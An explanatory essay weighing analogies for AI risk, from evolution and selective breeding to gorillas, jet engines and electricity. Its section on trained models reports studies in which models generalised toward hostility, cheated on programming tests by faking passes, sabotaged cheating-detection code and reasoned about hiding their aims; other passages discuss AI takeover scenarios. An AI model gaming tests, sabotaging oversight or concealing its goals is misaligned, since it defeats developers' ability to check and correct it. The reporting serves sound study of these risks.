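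Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, pointed out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, imagines someone offering to kill you now and replace you with a thing that will use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. If you wanted genetic fitness above all, this would be close to the best possible offer, but most people would find it abhorrent.

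Some critics reply that humans are a great success by evolution's measure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that if clever species usually lost interest in reproducing, the historical record should contain the ruins of some that did. Humans do far outnumber chimpanzees, by more than eight billion to a few hundred thousand. But Soares is making a claim about what people want, and a species can spread its genes for a long time while wanting other things, as long as those wants lead to children. The link between what people want and having children may now be weakening. The United Nations estimates that in more than half of countries, women have fewer than 2.1 children each, the number needed to keep the population steady.

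Others object that fitness only measures how strongly selection acts and was never a goal. One reader, replying to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, accepts most of the biology and agrees that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but still thinks the analogy is reasonable. The reader seems to be right, because the analogy requires only that selection consistently favoured genes with one effect and that people ended up wanting something else.

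### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares compare evolution to AI training in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

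Their main example is food. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, starts with human ancestors about as clever as squirrels. They couldn't understand metabolism, so they couldn't choose food for its effect on their genes, but natural selection could favour a taste for foods that happened to be nutritious. Their descendants kept the taste and invented ice cream, then sucralose, which is very sweet and provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only that selection favoured the spread of genes would have struggled to predict that people would buy such a sweetener.

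The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He paraphrases the general claim that knowing what process selected or trained a mind is little help in predicting what it will want outside the conditions of that process. He also repeats the book's example of the taste for the peacock's tail, which would have been hard to foresee.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a limited conclusion from the comparison itself. They write that the link between what developers train an AI for and what it ends up caring about would be complicated, impossible for engineers to predict in advance, and perhaps unpredictable even in principle. They need further premises to conclude that everyone would die. Developers must fail to notice or repair some of the unwanted preferences, perhaps because these appear only after the AI has reflected for a long time or built new AIs.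 The AI must also be powerful enough to act on them. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why chatbots that mostly try to help shouldn't give people hope, Soares used the analogy to argue against inferring what an AI will want from how well it behaves in familiar conditions.

### Two ways to match the parts

The argument depends on which biological process is compared to an AI's training run. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution. Their critics usually use a person's lifetime of learning, and compare evolution to the search for a design that can learn.

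| AI training | Evolution as training | Lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | natural selection | learning in the brain |
| Weights | genes | connections between neurons |
| Measure that training improves | inclusive genetic fitness | the brain's reward signals and prediction errors |
| Training data | ancestral environments | one person's experiences |
| Architecture and training code | no clear equivalent | the genome |
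| Use after training | life in the modern world | the same person in a new situation |

The ice cream example supports different conclusions depending on whether AI training is compared to evolution or to a person's lifetime. If evolution was the training run, it trained people on foods such as honey and game, and in the modern world their tastes no longer serve their original purpose. If the lifetime is the training run, a child eats ice cream, circuits present from birth produce a reward, and the child wants more, so training produced a liking for what it rewarded. Contraception isn't a training failure on this view either, because the brain rewards sex and affection and has no signal for genetic fitness.

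Someone who compares AI training to evolution should expect developers to be surprised by what their systems want. If training is more like the learning a person does within a lifetime, an AI should want things similar to what its training rewarded, and developers mostly need to choose carefully what to reward.

But the lifetime comparison doesn't show that the problem is easy. Quintin Pope, who prefers this comparison, is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. To show that people don't end up wanting reward itself, he imagines a button that would give a person the greatest possible reward signal forever but also kill a member of their family. Most people wouldn't press it, because they care about the family member and not about the signal. Pope adds that what people do want is still easy to relate to what they have found rewarding. Someone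 who grew up loving dogs, for example, probably wouldn't want a future without them or erase them if given great power.

### Pope's objection

Pope has made the fullest case against the evolution analogy. In 2023 he put the chance of doom at about 5%, so he doesn't dismiss the danger. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he divides learning systems into three levels. The top level contains the instructions that set up learning (the genome in people, the training code in AI). The middle level stores what the system has learned (in the brain's connections or the AI's weights). The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this knowledge to the current situation.

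Evolution changed the top level and had very little direct effect on the middle one. Parents don't pass on their skills and values in their genes, so each child has to learn them again. The human genome is also far too small to specify what each of the brain's connections should store. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. That is roughly one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the middle level directly at every step.

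Pope also thinks the move from the ancestral environment to the modern one is the wrong comparison for what developers want to know, which is how a system trained in one setting will behave in another. A child born today is a new learner whose training data is the modern world, not an ancestral human who has moved to a new setting. Two learners with different experiences will usually differ more than one learner does between two settings. People who treat evolution as training will therefore expect AI to be less predictable than it is.

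His other main point is that evolution never had a chance to make people want genetic fitness. Animal breeders use a simple equation for the effect of selection:

R = h² × S

*S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average of their generation, *h²* is the share of variation in the trait that comes from inherited differences, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If a farmer breeds from cattle that are 10 kg heavier than average and *h²* is 0.4, the calves will grow up about 4 kg heavier than the previous average. No early human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none wanted it more than others did, and both *S* and *R* were zero for that trait. A language model's training data, by contrast, contains a great deal about human values, so training could in principle attach the model's goals to them.

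In an earlier essay, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope adds that researchers can observe billions of people learning and run experiments on them, whereas the human species evolved once, long ago, under pressures that nobody knows in detail. (Those people share nearly the same genome, so they amount to far fewer than billions of independent cases.) He estimated that beliefs about how training shapes values should be based about 60% on human learning, 4% on evolution and 36% on everything else. In a later edit, he moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

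### How well the objection holds up

Changing weights directly isn't the same as changing values directly. Gradient descent works from the errors a network makes on its training examples. Suppose networks A and B give the same correct answers on every example, but A gives them because it cares about users and B because it wants high marks. If L is the average error, then

L(A) = L(B) = 0

The gradient is zero for both solutions, so training would leave either one unchanged. Which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and on which solutions gradient descent finds most easily, and researchers only partly understand this. Evolution had the same limit, since genes that led to the same number of descendants did equally well whatever desires they produced. This similarity doesn't depend on genomes or lifetimes, and it is the part of the analogy that Pope's objection doesn't undermine.

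Understanding a value doesn't guarantee adopting it. Many people have learned about inclusive genetic fitness since Hamilton described it, but hardly any have made it their aim. Pope could fairly answer that nobody's brain rewarded them for it, while developers do reward AI systems for treating people well. But those rewards come from human raters, or programs trained to imitate them, and go to behaviour that looks good to the raters. During training, behaviour that looks good and behaviour that is good will usually be the same.

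A narrower version of the ice cream example also holds. An adult who has never tasted anything sweeter than fruit will probably like ice cream at the first spoonful, before she has had time to learn. The circuits that respond to sugar evolved in an environment with no food like ice cream. In AI training, the nearest equivalent is a reward program that gives a high score to something its designers didn't have in mind. Pope's advice for avoiding an AI version of ice cream is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He grants that this is hard to follow, because the reward often comes from a trained network whose exact behaviour nobody knows.

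People have also used the evolution analogy to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that methods for controlling AI don't keep up with. Human abilities took off suddenly by evolutionary standards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes this to culture. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning died with the learner. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than it could through genes. These numbers are illustrative and rest on the assumption that a brain update is worth at least as much as an evolutionary one. Pope concludes that AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into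 training and relatively little into searching over designs. He therefore sees no reason to expect the human pattern to repeat, though he still thinks AI could advance very fast, for instance once AI systems do most AI research.

Pope illustrates the point with a fictional carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that insane space clowns run the company and fit landmines as hubcaps. The only lesson for other carmakers is to avoid landmines. Likewise, Pope argues, people who know why human abilities jumped, and know that the cause is absent from AI development, should stop citing evolution.

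Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this quite a leap. He says that standard would require people to reject most arguments from past cases, because someone can usually explain the past case by a mechanism that doesn't apply exactly to the new one. He also notes that the example would look different if the clowns had built the best cars in the world. A commenter on the same post defends the example, replying that two situations can look alike on the surface and have entirely separate causes.

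Pope's reasoning is valid, but it requires confidence that culture fully explains why humans advanced so rapidly, and that's doubtful. Many animals pass information to their young by means other than genes. Parents teach, mothers' hormones affect their offspring before birth, and beavers inherit dams. If such channels are common, opening one doesn't by itself explain why only humans advanced this way. Someone who is 80% confident in Pope's explanation should still let evolution influence her forecast a little.

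### What reviewers of the book said

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in his 2025 review that AI developers have advantages evolution lacked. They can watch a system in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape individual minds in detail, look inside them to some extent, and train against a desire for power. Above all, they are trying to produce systems that behave well in new conditions, whereas evolution had no aim.

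These differences are real, but they affect the premises about finding and repairing unwanted preferences, not the separate claim that training has complicated effects on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if all the complications appeared early and had easy solutions, only a fool would build a disastrous AI. So the disagreement is mostly about how good developers' methods are, and evolution can't provide much evidence about that. Some of the book's critics think this defence makes the argument tidier than it is in the book, since a popular book doesn't separate its premises so carefully.

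MacAskill's points fit a comparison with selective breeding better. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to the book's fourth chapter, argues that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding than natural selection, since someone chooses the goal. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had suggested that breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably work, at least up to current human abilities.

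A Soviet experiment makes this plausible. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that the tamest class had grown from 18% of pups in the tenth generation to between 70% and 80%. The tame foxes also had floppy ears and patchy coats more often, which nobody had selected for. Breeding for tameness may have produced these traits too, although later researchers found that some of them were present before the experiment began.

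The breeding comparison leaves out a change that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A chatbot has few ways to achieve its goals except by pleasing its users, but a much more capable system would have many others, including some that don't involve people. Developers can't safely test how a system would use such power, just as asking someone to pretend to be emperor of the galaxy wouldn't show how she would behave if she really were.

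*More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI training differs from evolution because the most capable systems learn from text that people wrote. They therefore absorb human values and ways of thinking, which natural selection had no way to supply. Collier adds that when chatbots have acted badly, they have done so in familiar ways, such as flattering users to keep them engaged. The reviewed book gives a reason to expect alien values, which is that developers train AI systems and don't design them by hand. Collier notes that Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write AI by hand, which makes it hard to believe that training is the real reason for it.

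In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier says she would agree there's an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies, but she rejects the claim that current methods are certain to fail. An analogy with a single past case supports the first claim much better than the second. One case of unexpected desires shows that they can arise, but it is very little evidence of how often they do.

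Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers an analogy instead of evidence, and no theory that data could refute. Mechanize builds training environments for AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The objection is fair for the claims about superintelligence, but less fair for the narrower claim that networks can acquire aims their developers didn't intend, because researchers can test that claim by training a network and examining it.

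### What trained models do

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the simplest demonstration in 2022. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, because that had always led to the coin.

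The agent's weights were the same in both tests, so Pope's distinction between one learner in two settings and two separate learners doesn't apply. The result supports the claim that training can reward several aims equally, with no guarantee that the agent learns the intended one. It gives less support to the claim that the outcome is unpredictable, because a developer who considered that the coin was always in the same place could have guessed the mistake. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels also made the mistake much rarer.

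Training language models has produced stranger results. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked it about other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In a January 2026 version of the study in *Nature*, the team reported rates as high as 50% for some models.

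In a control experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote the same kind of insecure code, but the users had requested it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples gave almost no hostile answers, so the code alone didn't cause the change. The model in the main experiment apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code without telling the user.

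The finding by Betley's team is good evidence that training on one narrow task can change behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. It is a problem for Pope, who wrote in his 2023 essay on the sharp left turn that training a model to do something in one circumstance mainly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances. He could reply that deceiving a programmer and wanting to enslave humanity are similar, since both are malicious. But developers would then need to know before training which similarities affect how a model generalises, and Betley's team came across this effect while studying something else.

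The same experiment weakens the comparison with evolution in two ways. People's taste for sugar began as a useful stand-in for nutrition, whereas the model's hostility didn't help it write insecure code. The hostility also resembled a fictional villain's rather than something alien, as Collier's point about human text would suggest. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside such models that was also strong when the models processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, a much faster change than anyone can make to human tastes.

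An Anthropic study from November 2025 comes closest to the evolution argument, because the unwanted behaviour came from rewards the developers meant for something else. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that every test had passed. They then rewarded the model for passing tests on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because cheating could succeed on them, and it learned to cheat.

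As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. This matches the worry that good behaviour in familiar conditions can hide a problem that remains elsewhere, so a chatbot's good behaviour in conversation is only limited evidence that it will behave well in other settings.

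The team found that stopping the model from cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and so did more varied safety training. Both results fit Pope's view. A third remedy doesn't fit neatly with either side's view. The researchers left the cheating in place but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same rewarded act taught the model different things depending on a sentence or two of context. Developers therefore can't predict what a model will become just by listing what they reward, but they can influence it by means that have no equivalent in natural selection.

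The researchers in all three studies knew what to look for or could recognise it when they saw it, and their systems were too weak to stop them from making repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about systems that could stop them, and no experiment has tested whether the same repairs would work on such systems.

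## Comparisons with a second species and with ordinary technology

The comparison with evolution is about where an AI system's aims come from, not what would happen if a very capable system had aims that people disliked. People who fear the outcome often point to what humans have done to other animals, while those who don't often point to technologies that once looked dangerous and became routine.

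### Gorillas and aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the animal comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he called it the gorilla problem. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell*, the ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged about ten million years ago. Humans became more intelligent, and the future of gorillas now depends on human choices. Russell asks why people would end up any better off than gorillas if they built machines much more intelligent than themselves.

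Gorillas depend on people, but this hasn't always gone badly for them. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, hunting and forest loss had reduced the number of mountain gorillas to about 250 by the early 1980s. There are now more than 600, because people decided to protect them. The case is strong evidence that a less capable species can lose control of its future, but weaker evidence that it will die out.

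Russell has also compared the arrival of advanced AI to the arrival of aliens. In a 2014 newspaper article, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that people would hardly tell it to call when it got here, but that this was more or less how they were treating AI. In his book, Russell has humanity answer the aliens' email with an out-of-office reply. This version is an argument for preparing early, and it doesn't depend on any claim about how humans came to dominate other apes.

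The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University has used an analogy with aliens to argue the opposite. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra from April 2025, he discussed people who want governments to act against AI risks but can't name an observable warning sign. He said their argument has the same structure as saying that "aliens might land here tomorrow without warning" and demanding costly preparations. In Russell's analogy, unlike Narayanan's, the aliens have sent a message. The two sides disagree about whether recent progress in AI amounts to such a message, and neither analogy can settle that.

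### What the species comparison assumes

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts (a group that researches the future of AI), breaks the species comparison into steps. The argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better, and that another "species" with abilities superior to humans' would come to dominate humans in the same way. It concludes that because AI will in effect be such a species, it will dominate humans.

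These steps leave out what an AI system would want. A pocket calculator is much better than people at arithmetic but has no power over them. To conclude that superior ability is dangerous, the argument has to assume that capability brings power, that AI systems will have aims of their own, and that those aims will conflict with human ones.

AI Impacts gives two objections to the link between capability and power. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. And humans may owe their position more to culture, which lets them store and share knowledge, than to individual intelligence. The elephant example does show that intelligence alone isn't enough. The point about culture is less reassuring than it seems, because developers train AI systems on much of what human culture has stored, and copies of a system can pool what they learn, as Hinton emphasises.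 But AI systems lack an economy of their own. People build and repair the data centres and power stations that AI runs on, whereas humans never needed gorillas. AI's dependence on people protects them while it lasts, though better robots would reduce it.

In a 2019 *New York Times* article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Russell wrote that machines have no objectives of their own, only those people give them, which distinguishes them from a rival species. He fears that people will specify an objective badly, and that a more intelligent machine will be more likely to achieve it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who leads AI Impacts, sets out the basic case for AI risk in order to look for holes in it. She gives three reasons why superhuman systems might pursue goals: goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally,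 and arguments about what makes choices coherent may imply that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more so over time.

Unlike a rival species, AI is a product, and the companies that sell it have a reason to make it trustworthy because their customers can leave. AI Impacts compares this to how people deal with companies, which are more competent than any individual but have to compete for customers. Yet customers also pay more for a system that can carry out a long task without supervision. Such a system has to pursue a goal, and the species argument depends on this kind of independence.

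Aims can conflict without hatred, and *Can Humanity Survive AI* points out that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, largely by accident. AI Impacts notes, more hopefully, that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent. But colonists and the people they ruled needed the same air, food and climate, which machines may not need. Because it is trained on human writing, an AI system is more likely than an unrelated species to share human concerns, but the experiments on trained models showed that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

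The largest difference is that gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, while people design AI. Critics raise this against the comparison, but Russell treats it as the way out. He proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose a household robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of costing her 20. If it acts at once, the expected value is

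0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the robot lets her decide, and she knows whether the action is good, she will allow it only if it is, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore does better by leaving her the off switch. The method works only while the robot is uncertain, because it would gain nothing by asking if it were sure the action was good. The method also assumes that developers can build such a robot, and today's chatbots don't work from an explicit estimate of what people want.

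### Aircraft engines and pens

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complains that people are spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is "just a tool". His speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes turn out to be living things rather than clothes on a chair, and Clark calls AI "a real and mysterious creature". He states his conclusion more than he argues for it, because "creature" already implies that AI has aims of some kind. "Tool" implies that it has none, so the sceptics' comparisons need the same scrutiny.

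LeCun's favourite comparison is with the jet engine. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that worrying about how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet in 1930 (Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one that January), and engineers later made them extremely reliable. In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, he adds that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but that designing one that doesn't required expertise and decades of fine-tuning.

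LeCun is right that engineers usually learn how to make a machine safe by building it. But they learn from failures, so the comparison assumes that people will survive the failures of AI and be able to correct them. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed everyone on board. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and varied the pressure in its cabin until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the fuselage. Manufacturers then built stronger aircraft. The crashes left everyone else free to study the wreckage, and nothing was trying to mislead them. *Time*'s editors added a note to LeCun's answer, acknowledging the lives lost to trial and error in aviation.

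LeCun also argues that a better turbojet is a safer one, and that AI will likewise become more controllable as it becomes more useful. Airlines need engines that don't explode, so the buyer's interest and the public's largely coincide in aviation. They may not coincide with AI, because a chatbot that flatters its users can be popular and still harm them.

He also picked an example that turned out well. After the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, airlines gave up on hydrogen airships instead of making them safe. Leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world for almost a century. A list of technologies that frightened people and later became safe doesn't show how often technologies become safe, because it leaves out the ones that didn't.

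LeCun's comparison with pens concerns a different danger, that people will misuse the technology. In a 2023 post on Twitter, he imagined an engineer announcing the ballpoint pen. Critics demand a ban because people could use it to write propaganda and hate speech, and a pencil magnate calls for pen makers to be licensed. The joke works well against rules that blame a writing tool for what people write, and against companies that want rules to hold back their rivals, because a pen does nothing until somebody picks it up and the writer chooses every word. The comparison is fairly good for a chatbot that drafts a letter on request, but much weaker for a system that people leave to work alone for hours. It does not address the fear that such a system might pursue an aim nobody gave it.

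When AI is compared with familiar software, Cotra replies that engineers write a program like Google Maps line by line, so they can look for the line responsible when it misbehaves. Nobody writes an AI system's behaviour that way, and developers don't fully understand what training produces. AI Impacts includes this on its list as an argument that powerful "black boxes" are more likely to have consequences that nobody wanted.

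Her reply rebuts the comparison with ordinary software, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. AI Impacts points out that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding them in depth. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane worked out how it relieves pain only in 1971. Trials had shown that it was safe enough before anyone knew how it worked. The same approach could work for AI if a system behaves in tests as it will later, but some AI systems can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

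### AI as normal technology

The most developed comparison with ordinary technology is Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit they find among both optimists and pessimists. In calling AI normal, they describe current AI, predict how it will develop in the foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it. A reader could accept one of these parts and reject another.

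The argument depends on the difference between inventing something and using it widely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a talk, Narayanan separates new methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slow process by which people adopt the products and adapt to them. According to You On AI Field Guide's *AI as Normal Technology*, the argument's main precedent is electricity, which took decades to reorganise industry. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in 1990. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, almost twenty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. Factories had been built around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with one large motor gained little.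 The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work, which often required a new building.

Narayanan expects similar delays with AI, since a system often has to learn a job inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive. He told Cotra that AI research tools were more useful than shopping agents because they produce text and don't take costly actions in the real world. He agreed that companies would one day find it absurd to operate without AI, but compared this to operating without the internet today.

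Electricity needed new wires in every building, while a company can offer a new model overnight to anyone with an internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people can have access to a model without using it, and that hospitals will still take years to change how they work. A more serious difference is that the internet doesn't make decisions. Cotra described a future in which human executives remain formally in charge but have to follow their AI's advice, because their rivals are all following advice from AIs too.

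Cotra also doubts that slow adopters matter much to the danger. Cautious hospitals and law firms determine when AI will have replaced every worker, but the first serious harm could come from whoever adopts it fastest, including criminals, whom no regulator slows down. She worries most about AI companies using their systems mainly to speed up AI research, so that the rest of the world sees little change until the systems are very powerful. In that case, the comparison with electricity would be a good guide to most of the economy but not to the AI companies' own research.

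oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a related point about logic. Even if the effects of AI arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. (The essay supports some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions all the same.) Narayanan and Kapoor, for their part, don't think that past technologies allow detailed predictions. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that the social effects of powerful technologies are often unpredictable. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had expected, hadn't materialised.

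### How the choice of precedent fixes the answer

A reference class is the set of past cases against which someone judges a new one. A simple formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century shows how much depends on it. If an outcome occurred in *s* of *n* past cases, and one knows nothing else, the probability that it will occur in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 technologies that transformed societies, from the domestication of plants to the internet and nanotechnology. None has ended human control of the future. The species comparison could use four other kinds of human that went extinct within the last 100,000 years: Neanderthals, Denisovans and two small-bodied species from islands in South-East Asia. It could also include the seven living species of great ape other than humans, all of which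 are endangered.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Cases with that outcome | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 transforming technologies | humans lose control | 0 of 24 | 4% |
| 4 other kinds of human | extinction | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| The same 4 and 7 great apes | extinction | 4 of 11 | 38% |
| The same 4 and 7 great apes | extinction or dependence on humans | 11 of 11 | 92% |

Each estimate follows correctly from its own list, but they range from 4% to 92%, and none is worth using as a forecast. The species cases all involve the same dominant species, so they are closer to one case than to eleven, and nobody knows how far modern humans caused the other kinds of human to disappear. The zero in the top row was also certain in advance, since people who had already lost control of their future would not be compiling lists of technologies. The result depends almost entirely on which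 list is chosen, and the formula provides no way to choose one.

Advanced AI can also be compared to human institutions such as markets, bureaucracies and corporations. In a 2025 article with two colleagues, Farrell and Shalizi grouped large AI models with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what huge numbers of people know. Their *AI as Social Technology* (2026) objects to writers who treat advanced AI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions. AI Impacts compares AI to corporations and asks why they haven't already ended human control if competent agents with the wrong goals are so dangerous.

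People who fear AI often respond that AI differs from such precedents, because electricity had no goals, and corporations consist of people and can't think much faster than people do. Critics object that this response can be used to dismiss any precedent. The feared system doesn't exist yet, so people who fear it can always describe it as capable enough to escape whatever limited the earlier case. Critics add that the same people also dismiss evidence from today's systems, because those systems aren't superintelligent, and that this makes the belief in danger impossible to test.

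The objection is fair when someone merely asserts the difference. But sceptics do the same when they dismiss the gorilla comparison because people build AI, without explaining why building something keeps it under control. Either side's claim of a difference is more convincing if it implies something people could observe before the outcome.

Cotra and Narayanan did better than most by discussing what evidence would change Narayanan's mind, which was more useful than arguing about whether AI is more like electricity or a species. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if records from inside AI companies showed systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would change his views on much of what they had discussed. He would also reconsider if, within a year or two, a general assistant became reliable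 enough to book flights and send emails without specialised training. These questions are cruxes, meaning that their answers would change a person's credence in the disputed claim.

### Hinton's tiger cub and mother

Hinton has compared AI to a tiger cub to express both fear and hope. In an April 2025 interview with CBS News, he said people are like someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless she can be sure it won't want to kill her when it grows up. In Shanghai that July, he added that the owner can either get rid of the cub or find a way to make sure it never wants to kill her. He thinks getting rid of AI isn't realistic because it is too useful.

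In August, at a conference in Las Vegas, he compared AI to a mother instead of a tiger. Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, quoting CNN, reports that he repeated his sub-goal argument and concluded that people shouldn't expect to keep AI agents submissive. He said the only example of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he advised companies to give their systems "maternal instincts", so that an AI would protect people as a mother protects her child.

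The two comparisons are consistent. In both, one party is or becomes far stronger than the other, and the weaker party's safety depends on what the stronger one wants. Hinton changed only the stronger party's motive. Together, they show that if capability does bring power, the outcome will depend on the aims of AI systems, but they provide no evidence about what those aims will be.

The tiger cub analogy explains well why harmless behaviour now is little reassurance about later behaviour. But people know that adult tigers are dangerous because they have encountered many of them, and no one has yet encountered the AI equivalent of an adult tiger. A tiger's hunting instincts also come from millions of years of evolution as a predator, which AI systems haven't had.

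The more hopeful comparison of AI to a mother has the same weakness. A baby controls its mother only because she evolved to respond strongly to its crying, since ancestors who ignored their babies left fewer descendants. Nothing similar favours AI systems that look after people, so developers would have to train the instinct into them. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically but thought it vital that researchers work on it.

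His claim that this is the only such example is also doubtful. Patients direct surgeons who know far more than they do, and shareholders can dismiss a brilliant executive. Hinton could reply, probably rightly, that law and money work in these cases because the gap in intelligence is small. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that the comparison was the wrong way to frame the problem, and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Unlike real babies, who grow up and take charge of their own lives, the people in Hinton's comparison would need looking after forever.

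### What podcast guests disagree about

If people choose their comparisons to suit their conclusions, their disagreement should have some other source. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for that source in 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose interviews often last two or three hours. The latest version of the study, from September 2026, covers episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

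The researchers used three language models. Two separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and supporting premises. The third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into current or past facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and evaluations (judgements of what is good or bad). They also added premises that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated, and about three-quarters of the conclusions had at least one such premise.

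On existential risk, the team found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs. For each contradiction, the models looked for the premises that clashed and identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled another one. The researchers then compared the roots with the premises the speakers had used. If people were equally likely to disagree about any kind of premise, the two columns would match.

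| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

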